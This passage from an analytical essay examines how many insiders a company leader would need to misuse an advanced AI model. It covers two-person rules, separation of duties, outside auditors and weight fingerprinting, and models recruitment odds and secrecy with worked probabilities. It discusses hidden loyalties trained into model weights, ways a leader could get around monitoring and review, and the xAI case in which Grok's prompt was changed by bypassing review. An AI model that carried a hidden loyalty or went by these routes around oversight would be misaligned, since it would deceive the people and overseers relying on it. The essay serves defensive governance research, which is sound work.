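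### Requiring more than one person

A *two-person rule* requires at least two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for the highest of those levels, adopts a version from NIST, the US standards agency, with an emphasis on operations involving protected models and the cryptographic keys that guard them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a designated custodian. One reason for the rule is that private companies have limited ability to vet staff against sophisticated adversaries, which makes relying on any single employee risky.

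For a leader who could previously act alone, the rule raises the number of helpers needed from zero to one. The leader now has to approach somebody, and that person might report the request. The rule adds no protection if the second person approves whatever the boss sends. NIST's guidance suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, since a helper is useful only while on duty. The custodian requirement has a less certain effect. It ensures that someone with a particular responsibility for the weights takes part, but if a company has only two or three custodians, a leader knows whose consent to seek.

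NIST also warns that requiring two people can be dangerous when someone has to respond immediately to protect the public or the environment. A company might reasonably allow one person to act alone in an emergency. One person is then enough for as long as the emergency lasts, so it matters a lot whether the leader can declare one.

A rule of this kind helps only if it covers every way of reaching the same result. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of who can do what in systems of AI agents, distinguishes between removing a route to an action and adding a necessary participant to it. The distinction also applies to people. A company that takes away an executive's standing access to the weights has removed a route. If it instead lets the executive keep the access but requires a reviewer's approval each time, the route remains, but nobody can use it alone. If one route requires three approvals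 and another requires none, the leader needs only as many people as the easier route requires.

*Separation of duties* divides a process among people or teams so that none of them can complete it alone. *AuthorityLens* traces the idea in computer security to a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson. Later researchers found that a fixed list of permissions may not be enough, because separation can also depend on what people have already done. For example, a company might allow an engineer to both write and review training code, as long as she never reviews her own code.

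Forethought proposes that different teams control different stages of development, and that more than one person review all the code that goes into a model. It wants human teams to keep this control even after AI systems can do the development work themselves. Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to authorise any change to the training data or to the software that filters it. Several people would also have to approve a model's release, and someone independent would check that the released model was the one they had approved. Without such rules, one or two people might be enough to change a model's loyalty. With a full set of them, it might take someone from each of the teams responsible for data, training, testing and release.

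The rules would make much less difference to private use. An executive who asks an existing model for advice changes no data, trains nothing and releases nothing, so the safeguards on those steps do not apply. Forethought's suggestions for guardrail-free models are more relevant. A company could offer these models only through an interface that records and monitors their use, or require several people to approve access.

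Forethought, like Banerjee and Aarne, says that many of these measures would reduce productivity and calls for research into less burdensome ones. A researcher who has to find a second person ten times a day will soon ask for an exception, and a company racing its rivals will be tempted to grant it. Forethought therefore suggests requiring approval from more people and closer review only for projects that use a lot of computing power. That seems a sensible compromise for changes of loyalty and large-scale private use, though it would not catch a leader who needed only a modest amount of computing power.

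### Limits that bind the chief executive

Most security rules rest on the assumption that the people in charge want them to work. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, can justify unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. A two-person rule does little to constrain a leader who can suspend it, and only slightly more to constrain one who can't suspend it but can choose, promote and dismiss the second person.

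The size of a sufficient group therefore depends partly on who can change the rules. If the chief executive can change them alone, requiring two signatures may add nobody to the group. If a change needs the board's consent, the chief executive also has to persuade or deceive its members. Forethought wants security that holds against even the most senior insiders, and strong, independent boards. Davidson said on AXRP that, in practice, there were few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies. OpenAI's board had the formal authority to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last, so a board may add less than its formal authority suggests.

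Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies inside each company. A board would oversee decisions about internal use, and a team would supervise that use through technical monitoring and human review. They also propose tiered access to the most advanced internal systems, based on need and possibly on security clearance. The two bodies would put more people in a position to object. The number of these people a leader would have to win over depends on who appoints them and whether the leader can overrule them.

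Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards while seizing power, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. Neither a company nor a government can rewrite a contract between them without the other's agreement. Safeguards that impose little burden and have well-known reasons behind them are harder to abolish without arousing suspicion. Forethought also thinks that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would take an easy chance but not work to create one.

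If that last argument is right, even a modest rule could do a lot of good. An executive who can already use an unmonitored model might drift into misusing it one question at a time, but one who must first ask a colleague to switch off the monitoring has to decide to do something plainly improper in front of someone else. Forethought offers no evidence about how many leaders are opportunists, and it would be hard to collect any. But the argument doesn't require the safeguards to stop a determined plotter, who could probably find two people to help in a company of 1,000 that he or she runs.

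### Evaluators from outside the company

A company's leader has less control over an evaluator who works inside the company but for another employer, because the leader can't promote or dismiss the evaluator or set their pay. If the company cannot deploy a model without the evaluator's approval, the leader needs the consent of one more person, who has less to lose by refusing than an employee would. If the evaluator can only inspect and report, the leader can proceed without approval but has to hope that the evaluator misses the evidence.

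The access evaluators need depends on the aim they are meant to catch. To find a change in a model's loyalty, they need far more access than an ordinary user has. Banerjee and Aarne think that testing a model's answers alone is unlikely to uncover hidden behaviour, and that examining its internal workings can often reveal what those tests miss. Forethought proposes giving auditors the model's internals and training data, and ideally also the training code, its change history and other relevant logs. If a company refuses to open all this to outsiders, Forethought's fallback is for internal teams to audit with full access and outsiders with less. That is better than nothing, but the people with full access would again work for the leader.

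An evaluator checking for private use would learn little from the weights, because the model has not changed. They would need records of who is using which model, for what purpose and with how much computing power. An evaluator checking for copying needs records of who has read or moved the weights. Someone with deep access to only one of these sources may be no obstacle to a leader whose misuse would show up in another, so the presence of outside evaluators is weak evidence of how many people a leader would have to get past.

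Competitors could also act as a check. Davidson suggested on AXRP that two companies that trained their AI systems separately could have those systems examine each other for secret loyalties. A leader would then have to deceive a company they had no authority over, or find an accomplice there. This works only while the companies are roughly equal. If one is far ahead, the other's systems may not be good enough to find what the leader has hidden.

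### Fewer people with access, or more witnesses

The usual way to protect something valuable is to give fewer people access to it. A foreign intelligence service could bribe, threaten or deceive anyone who can copy the weights. If each such person had an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, a company with 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of losing its model, and a company with five would have about a 5% chance. A security team that worried only about theft would therefore give access to five people rather than 100.

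But the 95 people who lost their access would no longer see what happened to the weights, and nobody would need their consent. If the chief executive was one of the remaining five, he or she would have only four colleagues to persuade, avoid or replace. The restriction therefore lowers the risk from spies but raises the risk from the chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne face the same problem on a smaller scale. They recommend dividing the work on data filters among separate teams so that no insider understands the whole system, but note in a footnote that this concentrates power in the few researchers who do.

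Forethought considers a coup most likely when only one person or group has access to AI abilities, and recommends sharing different abilities to different degrees. It would share skill in strategy and general intellectual work widely, and publicly where possible, because an ability everyone has gives nobody an advantage. It would limit military research abilities to a few users and have several government bodies oversee them. It would give hacking skills first to the people who defend critical systems, under close monitoring.

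Part of the conflict comes from treating access as one thing. Permissions to copy a model, use it and see what others do with it are separate, and a company can give them to different numbers of people. It could let five people handle the weights, require two of them for every operation, let 200 researchers use the model through a monitored interface, and show the usage records to auditors and board members who can neither handle the weights nor use the model. Someone trying to steal the weights would then have few people to target, while many people would still be able to see what a leader did with the model.

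Some witnesses need no access to the weights. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training, which is a short code calculated from the weights. Any change to the weights would almost certainly produce a different code. If several people keep copies of the fingerprint in different places, they can have the model checked against it regularly, and a stolen copy wouldn't give anyone the model. The method can't show whether someone tampered with the model before the fingerprint was taken. Banerjee and Aarne note that checking a model during training is much harder, because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

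Usage records can contain trade secrets or dangerous information, and each person who reads them could leak them. Readers also need enough expertise and time to recognise that something is wrong. The conflict is most acute for models that are good at AI research. Forethought would share these models with employees from several teams and with auditors, so that nobody could create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. But the models could also help any one of those people create a secret loyalty, so Forethought wants the company to record work done with the models and check it against each person's official duties.

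## How the two requirements differ in logic, with worked numbers

Access rules determine both how many helpers a leader needs and how many refusals it would take to stop the leader. These two numbers can differ greatly.

The theory of simple games, a part of game theory that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, defines both numbers exactly. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, described these as games where each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent". In a shareholders' vote, for example, a group gets what it wants if it has enough votes and gets nothing otherwise. A winning coalition is the same thing as a sufficient group, and *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026), which applies the theory to sorting options by several criteria, equates the two terms.

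The theory assigns every group within a set of people the value 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. An empty group loses, everyone together wins, and adding people to a winning group never makes it lose. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) defines a blocking group as one where the people outside it cannot win by themselves. *The topology of simple games* (2025) adds the condition that the blocking group cannot win by itself either. The broader definition suits a company better, because a leader facing a refusal cares whether the remaining people can do the job, not whether the people refusing could have done it.

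### Six hundred of a thousand, or two of twenty

Suppose that any k of n people suffice for some outcome. If b of them refuse, n − b are left, and these are too few as soon as n − b is less than k. So:

smallest blocking group = n − k + 1

Suppose the invented company can keep going with any 600 of its 1,000 employees, while a particular misuse needs any two of the 20 people with special access, called administrators here for simplicity. These figures and all the probabilities that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them at a real company.

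Stopping the company takes 401 refusals, about 40% of the staff. Stopping the misuse takes only 19, but that is 95% of the administrators. A strike can therefore succeed even if more than half of the staff refuse to join. Refusals can stop the misuse only if no more than one administrator is willing to take part, because two are enough to carry it out.

A walkout of 950 people would halt the company, since the remaining 50 could not run it. But the leader could still carry out the misuse if two of those 50 were administrators willing to help. If the 950 were chosen at random, there would be about a 26% chance that two or more administrators had stayed. If 600 people chosen at random walked out, the company would also stop, but the chance that at least two administrators had stayed would be over 99.9%. A very large walkout can therefore block a misuse if nearly all the administrators join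 it, but a leader would presumably try hardest to keep them.

Most people's intuitions about coalitions probably come from voting, where this gap hardly exists. In a majority vote of 1,000 people, 501 can pass a motion and 500 can block it. Two separate groups can't both have a majority, just as a company of 1,000 can't contain two separate groups of 600. But twenty administrators can form ten separate pairs, each able to carry out the misuse without the others. If nine pairs refuse, the tenth can still carry it out unless one of its members refuses too.

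### When people are not interchangeable

The formula n − k + 1 works only if anyone in the pool can stand in for anyone else. *Resiliency Policies in Access Control* (Li, Tripunitara and Wang, 2006) describes an office of five treasurers in which paying out money requires separate permissions to endorse the request, issue the cheque and log the payment. Nobody holds all three, so a payment takes at least two people. If any two of the five would do, blocking a payment would take four refusals. But only Alice, Bob and Carl can endorse requests, so those three can block every payment.

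Li and colleagues studied staff absences, such as those due to illness, but a treasurer who refuses has the same effect on the payment as one who is ill. They called the number of people who hold the scarcest permission the *tolerance bound*. It always equals the size of the smallest blocking group, which is three in their office.

A company can find its tolerance bound by counting who holds each permission. Finding the smallest group that together holds every permission is much harder, because no known method is fast in all cases. With 20 administrators, a computer can check all of the roughly one million possible groups. But a company with thousands of overlapping accounts could easily know how many absences it can survive without knowing how few people together hold every permission.

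Separation of duties deliberately makes people less interchangeable. *The topology of simple games* gives a small example in which a group wins if it contains at least one of two players and at least one of two others. Either pair can block by refusing together. A company would get the same structure if it divided 15 people into three teams of five and required someone from each team. A leader would then need three helpers, and any one team could stop the plan even if the other ten people wanted to help.

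Suppose that each of the 15 would knowingly help with a probability of 5%, and that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's. If any one of them is enough, the chance that at least one is willing is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

If the leader needs one from each team, every team has to contain a willing person. For a single team of five the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and for all three it is

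(1 − 0.95⁵)³ ≈ 1.2%

The table compares these rules with two others, on the same assumption of 5%.

| Who has to help | Smallest sufficient group | Smallest blocking group | Chance that enough people are willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 15 | 1 | 15 | 54% |
| Any 3 of 15 | 3 | 13 | 3.6% |
| One from each of three teams of five | 3 | 5 | 1.2% |
| One from each of three teams of ten | 3 | 10 | 6.5% |

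Most of the drop from 54% comes from needing three people instead of one. Dividing the staff into teams cuts the chance by another factor of three, and it also lets five people block the misuse by refusing, where it would otherwise take 13.

Larger teams undo part of this. Doubling each team from five to ten leaves the number of helpers needed at three, but the leader has twice as many people to choose from in each team, and twice as many have to refuse to stop the leader. A company has good reason to want larger teams because people fall ill, go on holiday and resign. Li and colleagues showed that a company can add staff with the same permissions as existing staff without breaking a rule that at least three people must take part. Doubling the teams would therefore still satisfy the rule, but it would make the chance of finding three willing people five times as high.

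*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) connects simple games with the reliability of systems made of many parts, where a blocking group corresponds to a set of parts whose failure stops the system. Engineers add spare parts so that a few failures can't stop it. Spare administrators likewise keep a company running through absences and strikes, but they also allow a misuse to go ahead when some administrators refuse to help. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites, and *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that more security forces might produce less security. If any guard can open the door alone, adding guards increases the chance that one of them will.

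Under the same 5% assumption, only about 50 of the 1,000 employees would knowingly work for a leader they thought was seizing power, and the chance of finding the 600 needed to run the company would be practically zero. About 60% of employees would have to be willing for the company to have an even chance of carrying on. For a misuse that needs any two of 20 administrators, the chance of finding two is 26% when each is willing with a probability of 5%. It reaches 50% when that probability is about 8%, so there could be enough people for the misuse even if the great majority of the workforce would refuse.

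### The risk of asking

A leader doesn't know in advance who the willing people are, and asking the wrong person may expose the plan. Suppose that a person agrees with probability p, and that someone who refuses reports the request with probability r. Each request then has three possible results:

- the person agrees, with probability p
- the person refuses and reports it, with probability (1 − p)r
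- the person refuses and says nothing, with probability (1 − p)(1 − r)

After a silent refusal the leader can ask somebody else, so only an agreement or a report ends the search. If the pool is large enough that the leader never runs out of people, the chance that the search ends in an agreement is

p / (p + (1 − p)r)

With p at 5% and r at 10%, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports the request is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. The leader would have to ask about seven people, on average, before one of them agreed or reported the request. If half of those who refuse report it, the chance falls to about 10%, and the leader would ask only about two people on average.

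A plan that needs three helpers needs three such searches to succeed in a row, so its chance of success is the cube of the chance for one search. That is about 4% when r is 10%, and about 0.1% when r is 50%. Raising the reporting rate from 10% to 50% therefore makes it nearly 50 times less likely that a leader recruits three people without anyone reporting it. A company that can't make its employees more honest may still be able to make them more likely to report, which on these assumptions would make such plans much less likely to succeed.

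Real pools are small, which makes misuse a little harder still. In a team of five, with p at 5% and r at 10%, the leader finds a helper before anyone reports only 19% of the time, because all five may refuse quietly and leave nobody else to ask. If the leader needs a helper in each of three such teams, the chance falls to about 0.7%, compared with 31% if any one of the 15 people would do.

A helper who has agreed may also talk later. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* modelled supposed scientific conspiracies, such as those that would require thousands of researchers to keep quiet. In the version of the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, each of N conspirators has a small chance p of revealing the secret in a given period, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one does so is

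1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person had a 1% chance of revealing the secret in a year, it would come out within the year about 3% of the time with three conspirators and 99.8% of the time with 600. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* estimates that a conspiracy of a few thousand people would fail within decades, and one of hundreds of thousands in less than five years. These figures are a good reason to doubt that a large workforce could keep a secret, but they offer little reassurance about a plan that needs three people and only has to stay hidden for a year or two.

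### How much depends on the assumptions

The weakest assumption is that the leader asks people at random. In practice leaders choose whom to hire, whom to promote into sensitive jobs and whom to ask, and they may have known some of these people for years. If they can find people who would agree half of the time, the results change completely:

| Chance of agreeing (p) | Chance that a refuser reports (r) | One helper before a report | Three helpers before a report |
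|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 4% |
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 91% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 30% |

If a leader chooses well, raising the reporting rate to 50% reduces their chance of finding three helpers from 75% to 30%. That reduction is useful, but it falls far short of the near certainty of a report implied by the lower value of p.

The 5% figure may also be unrealistic. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo had an experimenter make an unethical request to 149 people. Of these, 77% complied, 14% refused, and about 9% reported it. With those rates, the formula gives a 90% chance of finding one helper before a report, and a 72% chance of finding three. Helping to seize power is a far more serious request, so compliance ought to be much lower. Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders who tamper with models may face criminal prosecution and civil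 claims, which they expect to deter some of them. Still, the experiment suggests that people who imagine themselves refusing shouldn't assume that their colleagues would. Giving a false reason for the request would raise p further, because the person asked would not know what they were agreeing to.

The value of r is just as uncertain. It depends on where reports go as well as on employees' courage, because a report stops a leader only if it reaches someone who can act on it. If every complaint ends up with the leader's own subordinates, r is close to zero, however many employees complain.

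The calculations also assume that each person decides independently, but colleagues read the same news, work under the same incentives and watch each other. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told people to give someone what they believed were electric shocks, and about 65% continued to the maximum voltage. More than 90% did so after watching another person do it, while only 10% did after watching others refuse.

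As a rough example, suppose there is a 10% chance that events make each person 50% likely to help, perhaps because they come to believe that a dangerous rival is about to win, and that otherwise nobody would help. The average willingness is still 5%. The chance that at least one of 15 people is willing falls from 54% to 10%, because the willing people are now concentrated in a few situations. But the chance of finding at least one in each of three teams rises from 1.2% to 9%. Separation of duties has lost nearly all its advantage, since whatever persuades one team probably persuades the other two.

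Correlation can also help the people who refuse. If one respected administrator says no in front of the others, several more may follow. But if a company hires all its administrators from the chief executive's former colleagues, they will probably agree together, and dividing them into three teams would do little to change that.

A leader who already holds all the access needs no helpers. With k = 0, the formula for the smallest blocking group gives n + 1 people when there are only n, so no number of refusals can stop the misuse. The leader doesn't have to ask anyone for help, so nobody can report the request, although someone might still notice what the leader is doing. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario close to this, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers receive unrestricted access to their company's next AI system. They contrast it with a traditional coup, which needs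 many human conspirators.

More capable models could reduce k even if the access rules stayed the same. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a forum post about the spread of systems like Anthropic's Mythos, predicts that the "minimum viable coalition" for disrupting a country's politics will shrink as such models make attacks faster and less dependent on expertise. The post is about attackers in general, but a company leader with the necessary permissions could also use a model for work that would otherwise take a skilled accomplice. The number of people needed to run the company might stay at 600 while the number needed for the misuse fell from two to none.

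### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied a similar contrast in public goods, which benefit everyone in a community, whether or not they contributed. They had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of what its members put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added cases in which only the smallest contribution counts (the *weakest link*) or only the largest (the *best shot*). Kovenock and Roberson recount his example of the weakest link, a circular island where each resident builds part of the dike around the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest part, however high the rest is.

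If any one administrator can enable a misuse, resistance to it is a weakest-link good. With twenty administrators, the misuse can go ahead even if nineteen refuse. For the leader, finding a helper is a best-shot problem, because only the most willing person matters. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses contests between a group of defenders that is only as strong as its weakest member and a group of attackers that is as strong as its best. In equilibrium, only one attacker makes any effort.

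Under separation of duties, the leader needs at least one willing person in every team, so the plan fails if any team has none. This makes misuse a weakest-link problem. Running the company has always partly been one too, because it depends on the few people who maintain each essential system.

Hirshleifer found that people contribute too little to ordinary public goods, and that this problem is much milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. Reporting a plot is close to a best-shot good, since one well-documented report may be enough. If 51 employees know that they have all seen the same records, each may reasonably expect one of the others to speak up. Extra witnesses therefore raise the chance of a report by less than the formulas above suggest, because each witness may become less likely to report.

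### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful plan can also find a helper when nobody involved has bad motives. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes 20 imaginary countries that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide that it would be a mistake. One estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, which affects the whole world. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic of them.

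In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with an independent random error. If V is negative, each person has some probability p of wrongly judging it positive, and the chance that at least one does is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. With four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%. If two of the four have to agree, it falls to about 12%.

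The model only partly fits covert misuse. Its agents all want what is best for everyone, and each acts on their own judgment, whereas a leader may be selfish and can bribe or pressure the people they ask. But it shows why screening employees for honesty can't reduce p to zero. An honest administrator might sincerely believe that a plan to concentrate power would prevent something worse, and with enough administrators, one of them probably will.

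The curse also works in reverse when everyone has to agree. If an action is worth +1 and any of four people can veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly vetoes it is again about 50%. Requiring unanimous consent for everything would make a company very hard to misuse, but also very hard to run. This is a good reason to require several teams' consent for changing a model's training or copying its weights, but not for most other work.

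Bostrom and colleagues proposed a *principle of conformity*: people in such situations should be less ready to act alone, or to veto alone, than their own judgment suggests. In one version of their model, each person acts only if they estimate the action's value to be above a threshold. The best threshold is 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. An employee who reports a suspected plot is also acting alone, so the principle might seem to favour keeping quiet.

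*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the principle in general, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the historical record does not support it. A more specific objection applies to reports of a covert seizure. A mistaken report may harm the reporter and an innocent leader, but other people can investigate it before they act, and can usually drop a false one. If the employee wrongly stays silent, others may not get the chance to investigate until the seizure is hard to reverse.

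## Organisations run by many people and misused by a few

Nobody has measured the probabilities in those calculations, but court records and company statements give numbers for some past misuses, including four that suit this comparison. The founder of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, took its customers' money. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of passing user data to Saudi Arabia. Someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed its chatbot's instructions without authorisation.

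| Organisation | Approximate workforce | Known to have taken part, or accused of it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | a few hundred | 4 at the centre | up to three and a half years | a leaked balance sheet and a rush of withdrawals |
| Volkswagen | 600,000 | 6 supervisors and an unstated number of others | nine and a half years | outside road tests and regulators' questions |
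| Twitter | 3,600 | 2 employees | six months to a year | one left, and managers confronted the other |
| xAI (May 2025) | over 1,000 | undisclosed, possibly 1 | a few hours | users noticed strange answers |

FTX is the only one of the four cases in which the head of the company led the misuse. The other three show how few insiders misuse can require, but they show less about how a leader would recruit those insiders.

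### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX from its founding in 2019 until November 2022. He also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that was the exchange's largest customer. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), the ruling in which the Second Circuit appeals court upheld his conviction, summarises the trial evidence. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had given Alameda "special privileges" in the exchange's software. Alameda could draw on a $65 billion credit line, and some of the money customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account.

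The inner circle had two other members. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, used customers' money to repay Alameda's lenders and sent one lender a false balance sheet. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, falsified revenue figures and signed blank cheques that helped to hide the source of political donations. Bankman-Fried therefore had help from the people who controlled the exchange's software and the firm that received the money. He had not picked these helpers at random, which is how the earlier calculations assumed a leader would choose. Wang, for example, had been his friend for 15 years and his university roommate.

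Hundreds of other people kept deposits coming in by running and promoting the exchange, and most of them probably did not know where the money went. The arrangement also looked partly legitimate. Alameda was FTX's main market maker, meaning it stood ready to buy and sell so that customers could always trade, and FTX openly gave it credit for that purpose. An employee who noticed that Alameda owed the exchange money could easily think of an innocent reason.

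Some people learned more but didn't stop the scheme. Singh testified that he had wanted to resign because he knew he was becoming part of something "heinously criminal". FTX's general counsel told Bankman-Fried that the facts did not support the legal justifications he had asked for. The scheme ended because of outsiders. On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

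Bankman-Fried testified that he had made mistakes but had not taken customers' funds. The three insiders were cooperating with prosecutors, so they had a motive to blame him. But they had also admitted their own parts, so the figure of four participants is more reliable than their accounts of who directed whom.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's deception needed many more people than FTX's, and it lasted much longer. The company admitted in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice that six supervisors and other employees had deceived American regulators and customers from about May 2006 to November 2015. Its diesel cars met the legal limits during official tests but polluted far more on the road. The supervisors were senior staff below the company's top management board, and one was in charge of about 10,000 people.

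Several engineers objected, and in the autumn of 2006 some of them, with the support of their immediate bosses, took their concerns to the head of engine development. He decided to continue and, in effect, told those present not to get caught. The team argued about the project again the following year, and his successor let it go ahead. In 2012 engineers used a document to explain the software to two other supervisors, who told them to destroy the document. Some employees raised concerns again before one of those supervisors approved a change to the software in 2013.

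These employees had the skills the scheme needed, and some disliked it, but they never formed a blocking group because somebody always did the work. They also took their objections up the chain of command, where the people who could stop the project had decided to protect it. In the earlier model, a report ends the leader's search for helpers, whereas Volkswagen employees who objected internally were usually told to carry on.

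It is hard to say exactly how many people knew. The Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* accused six people, including a member of the certification group and the manager of the American office that applied for regulators' approval. The department also charged IAV, an outside engineering firm, which pleaded guilty, according to the department's case page. In Germany, a court convicted four former executives (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). Those verdicts could still be appealed, and Carscoops (2025) reported that proceedings against 31 defendants were still open.

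If all 35 of these people knew, though courts may clear some of them, and each had a 1% chance of revealing the secret in any year, the chance of it coming out within nine years would be about 96%. It stayed hidden for about that long, so the conspirators were either more discreet than that or lucky. We can't tell which from one case, but it is a reason not to assume that a few dozen people will soon give a secret away.

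Thousands more helped without knowing it. Factory workers built the cars, and dealers sold them as "clean diesel". In about 2014 Volkswagen told American customers and regulators that a software update would improve the cars. The update also made the cheating more reliable, but the mechanics who installed it during routine maintenance had no obvious reason to doubt Volkswagen's explanation.

The scheme began to fail in March 2014, when some Volkswagen employees learned of road tests by researchers at West Virginia University. Two of the three vehicles tested had emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. California regulators spent more than a year asking for an explanation, while Volkswagen supervisors offered false ones. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his superiors and told the regulators about the software. His defiance helped expose the scheme,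 but only after outsiders had found the discrepancy and regulators had pressed the company about it.

### Twitter

Reading private records takes much less help than designing an engine. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a man outside the company, Ahmed Almutairi, with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. The Department of Justice alleged that between November 2014 and May 2015, Almutairi and Saudi officials persuaded the two employees to look up the people behind certain accounts, some of whom had criticised the Saudi government.

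Abouammo dealt with media partners and Alzabarah was an engineer. According to a report on the complaint in Setopati, neither man's job required access to users' private information. Their credentials gave them access anyway. According to Security Magazine, the data consisted of email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and IP addresses. The Register's *Ex-Twitter staff charged with spying for Saudi royals* (2019) reported that Alzabarah alone allegedly leaked as many as 6,000 records. One recruit could therefore have done most of the damage.

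The number of people with access mattered more than the number whose work required it. If a company's tools let 500 employees open private records when only 50 have a reason to, a recruiter has ten times as many people to approach. The alleged inducements, a designer watch and tens of thousands of dollars, were modest for a government. No colleague had to approve the searches, and nobody else seems to have helped, even unknowingly.

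Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015. Managers confronted Alzabarah about his access that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah has not stood trial, so the claims against him remain allegations. Twitter's leaders had no part in this and wanted to stop it once they knew. A chief executive who wanted the same records would not have had to bribe anyone if the job came with access to them. The managers who confronted Alzabarah would also have been the chief executive's subordinates.

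### xAI and Grok

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other things. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) mentions a baseball podcast that had only asked about a player's statistics. The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's question. According to a company statement quoted by Gizmodo, somebody made the change at about 3:15 in the morning, and it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

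The change altered what a widely used AI system told the public, and nobody had to retrain the model to make it. xAI already required a reviewer to approve such changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that, according to the company, somebody had circumvented the review process. The author of the change could therefore make it without a reviewer's consent.

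It was also the second such incident in three months. In February 2025 Grok had received an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI attributed both incidents to unauthorised changes, according to The Decoder (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and it published Grok's prompts. Publishing them lets outsiders look for a biased instruction, though it wouldn't help them find a loyalty trained into the weights.

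xAI has not disclosed who made the May change, what job they held or whether anyone helped them. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the statement did not mention what had happened to the staff responsible. The whole account comes from the company, and no independent investigator has confirmed it. The word "unauthorized" also limits what such statements can show. If a chief executive ordered a similar change through the proper process, the company could truthfully call it authorised, so incident reports of this kind will mostly concern misuse by subordinates.

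Users noticed the May change quickly because it made Grok's answers absurd. A slight bias that appeared only when people asked about one politician or one competitor might have lasted much longer. The case is good evidence that it takes very few people to alter a deployed AI system, but weak evidence that others will notice in time.

### When two officials refused

In each of these cases, most of the people asked to help did so. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 20 October 1973, two of the most senior officials in the US Justice Department refused, but a third complied. President Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, who had demanded tapes of Nixon's conversations. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, refused to dismiss Cox and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. The solicitor general,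 Robert Bork, who was next in line, became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox that evening.

The Justice Department had tens of thousands of employees, but Nixon needed only one person with the attorney general's authority to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. When an official refused, that authority passed to the next in line. The first two refused, which delayed the dismissal by a few hours, and the third, Robert Bork, carried it out. The last person whose help a leader needs can give it for reasons that seem responsible to them. Bork thought the president was entitled to give the order and did not see himself as an accomplice to a crime. He later said he stayed on because further resignations would have left the department without leadership.

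Even so, the refusals turned what Nixon might have presented as a personnel decision into a national scandal. Within days he agreed to hand over the tapes he had tried to withhold, and members of Congress introduced resolutions to impeach him. A new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, continued the investigation and in July 1974 won a Supreme Court ruling that Nixon had to hand over more tapes. Nixon resigned two weeks later.

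Refusal had this effect because the public learned of it at once, and Congress and the courts had the power to respond. If an administrator at an AI company quietly declined to open an account for the chief executive, and a colleague opened it an hour later, nobody else would know about the request or the refusal. The administrator would have avoided taking part, but the misuse would be no less likely to succeed.

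### Thousands of helpers at Wells Fargo

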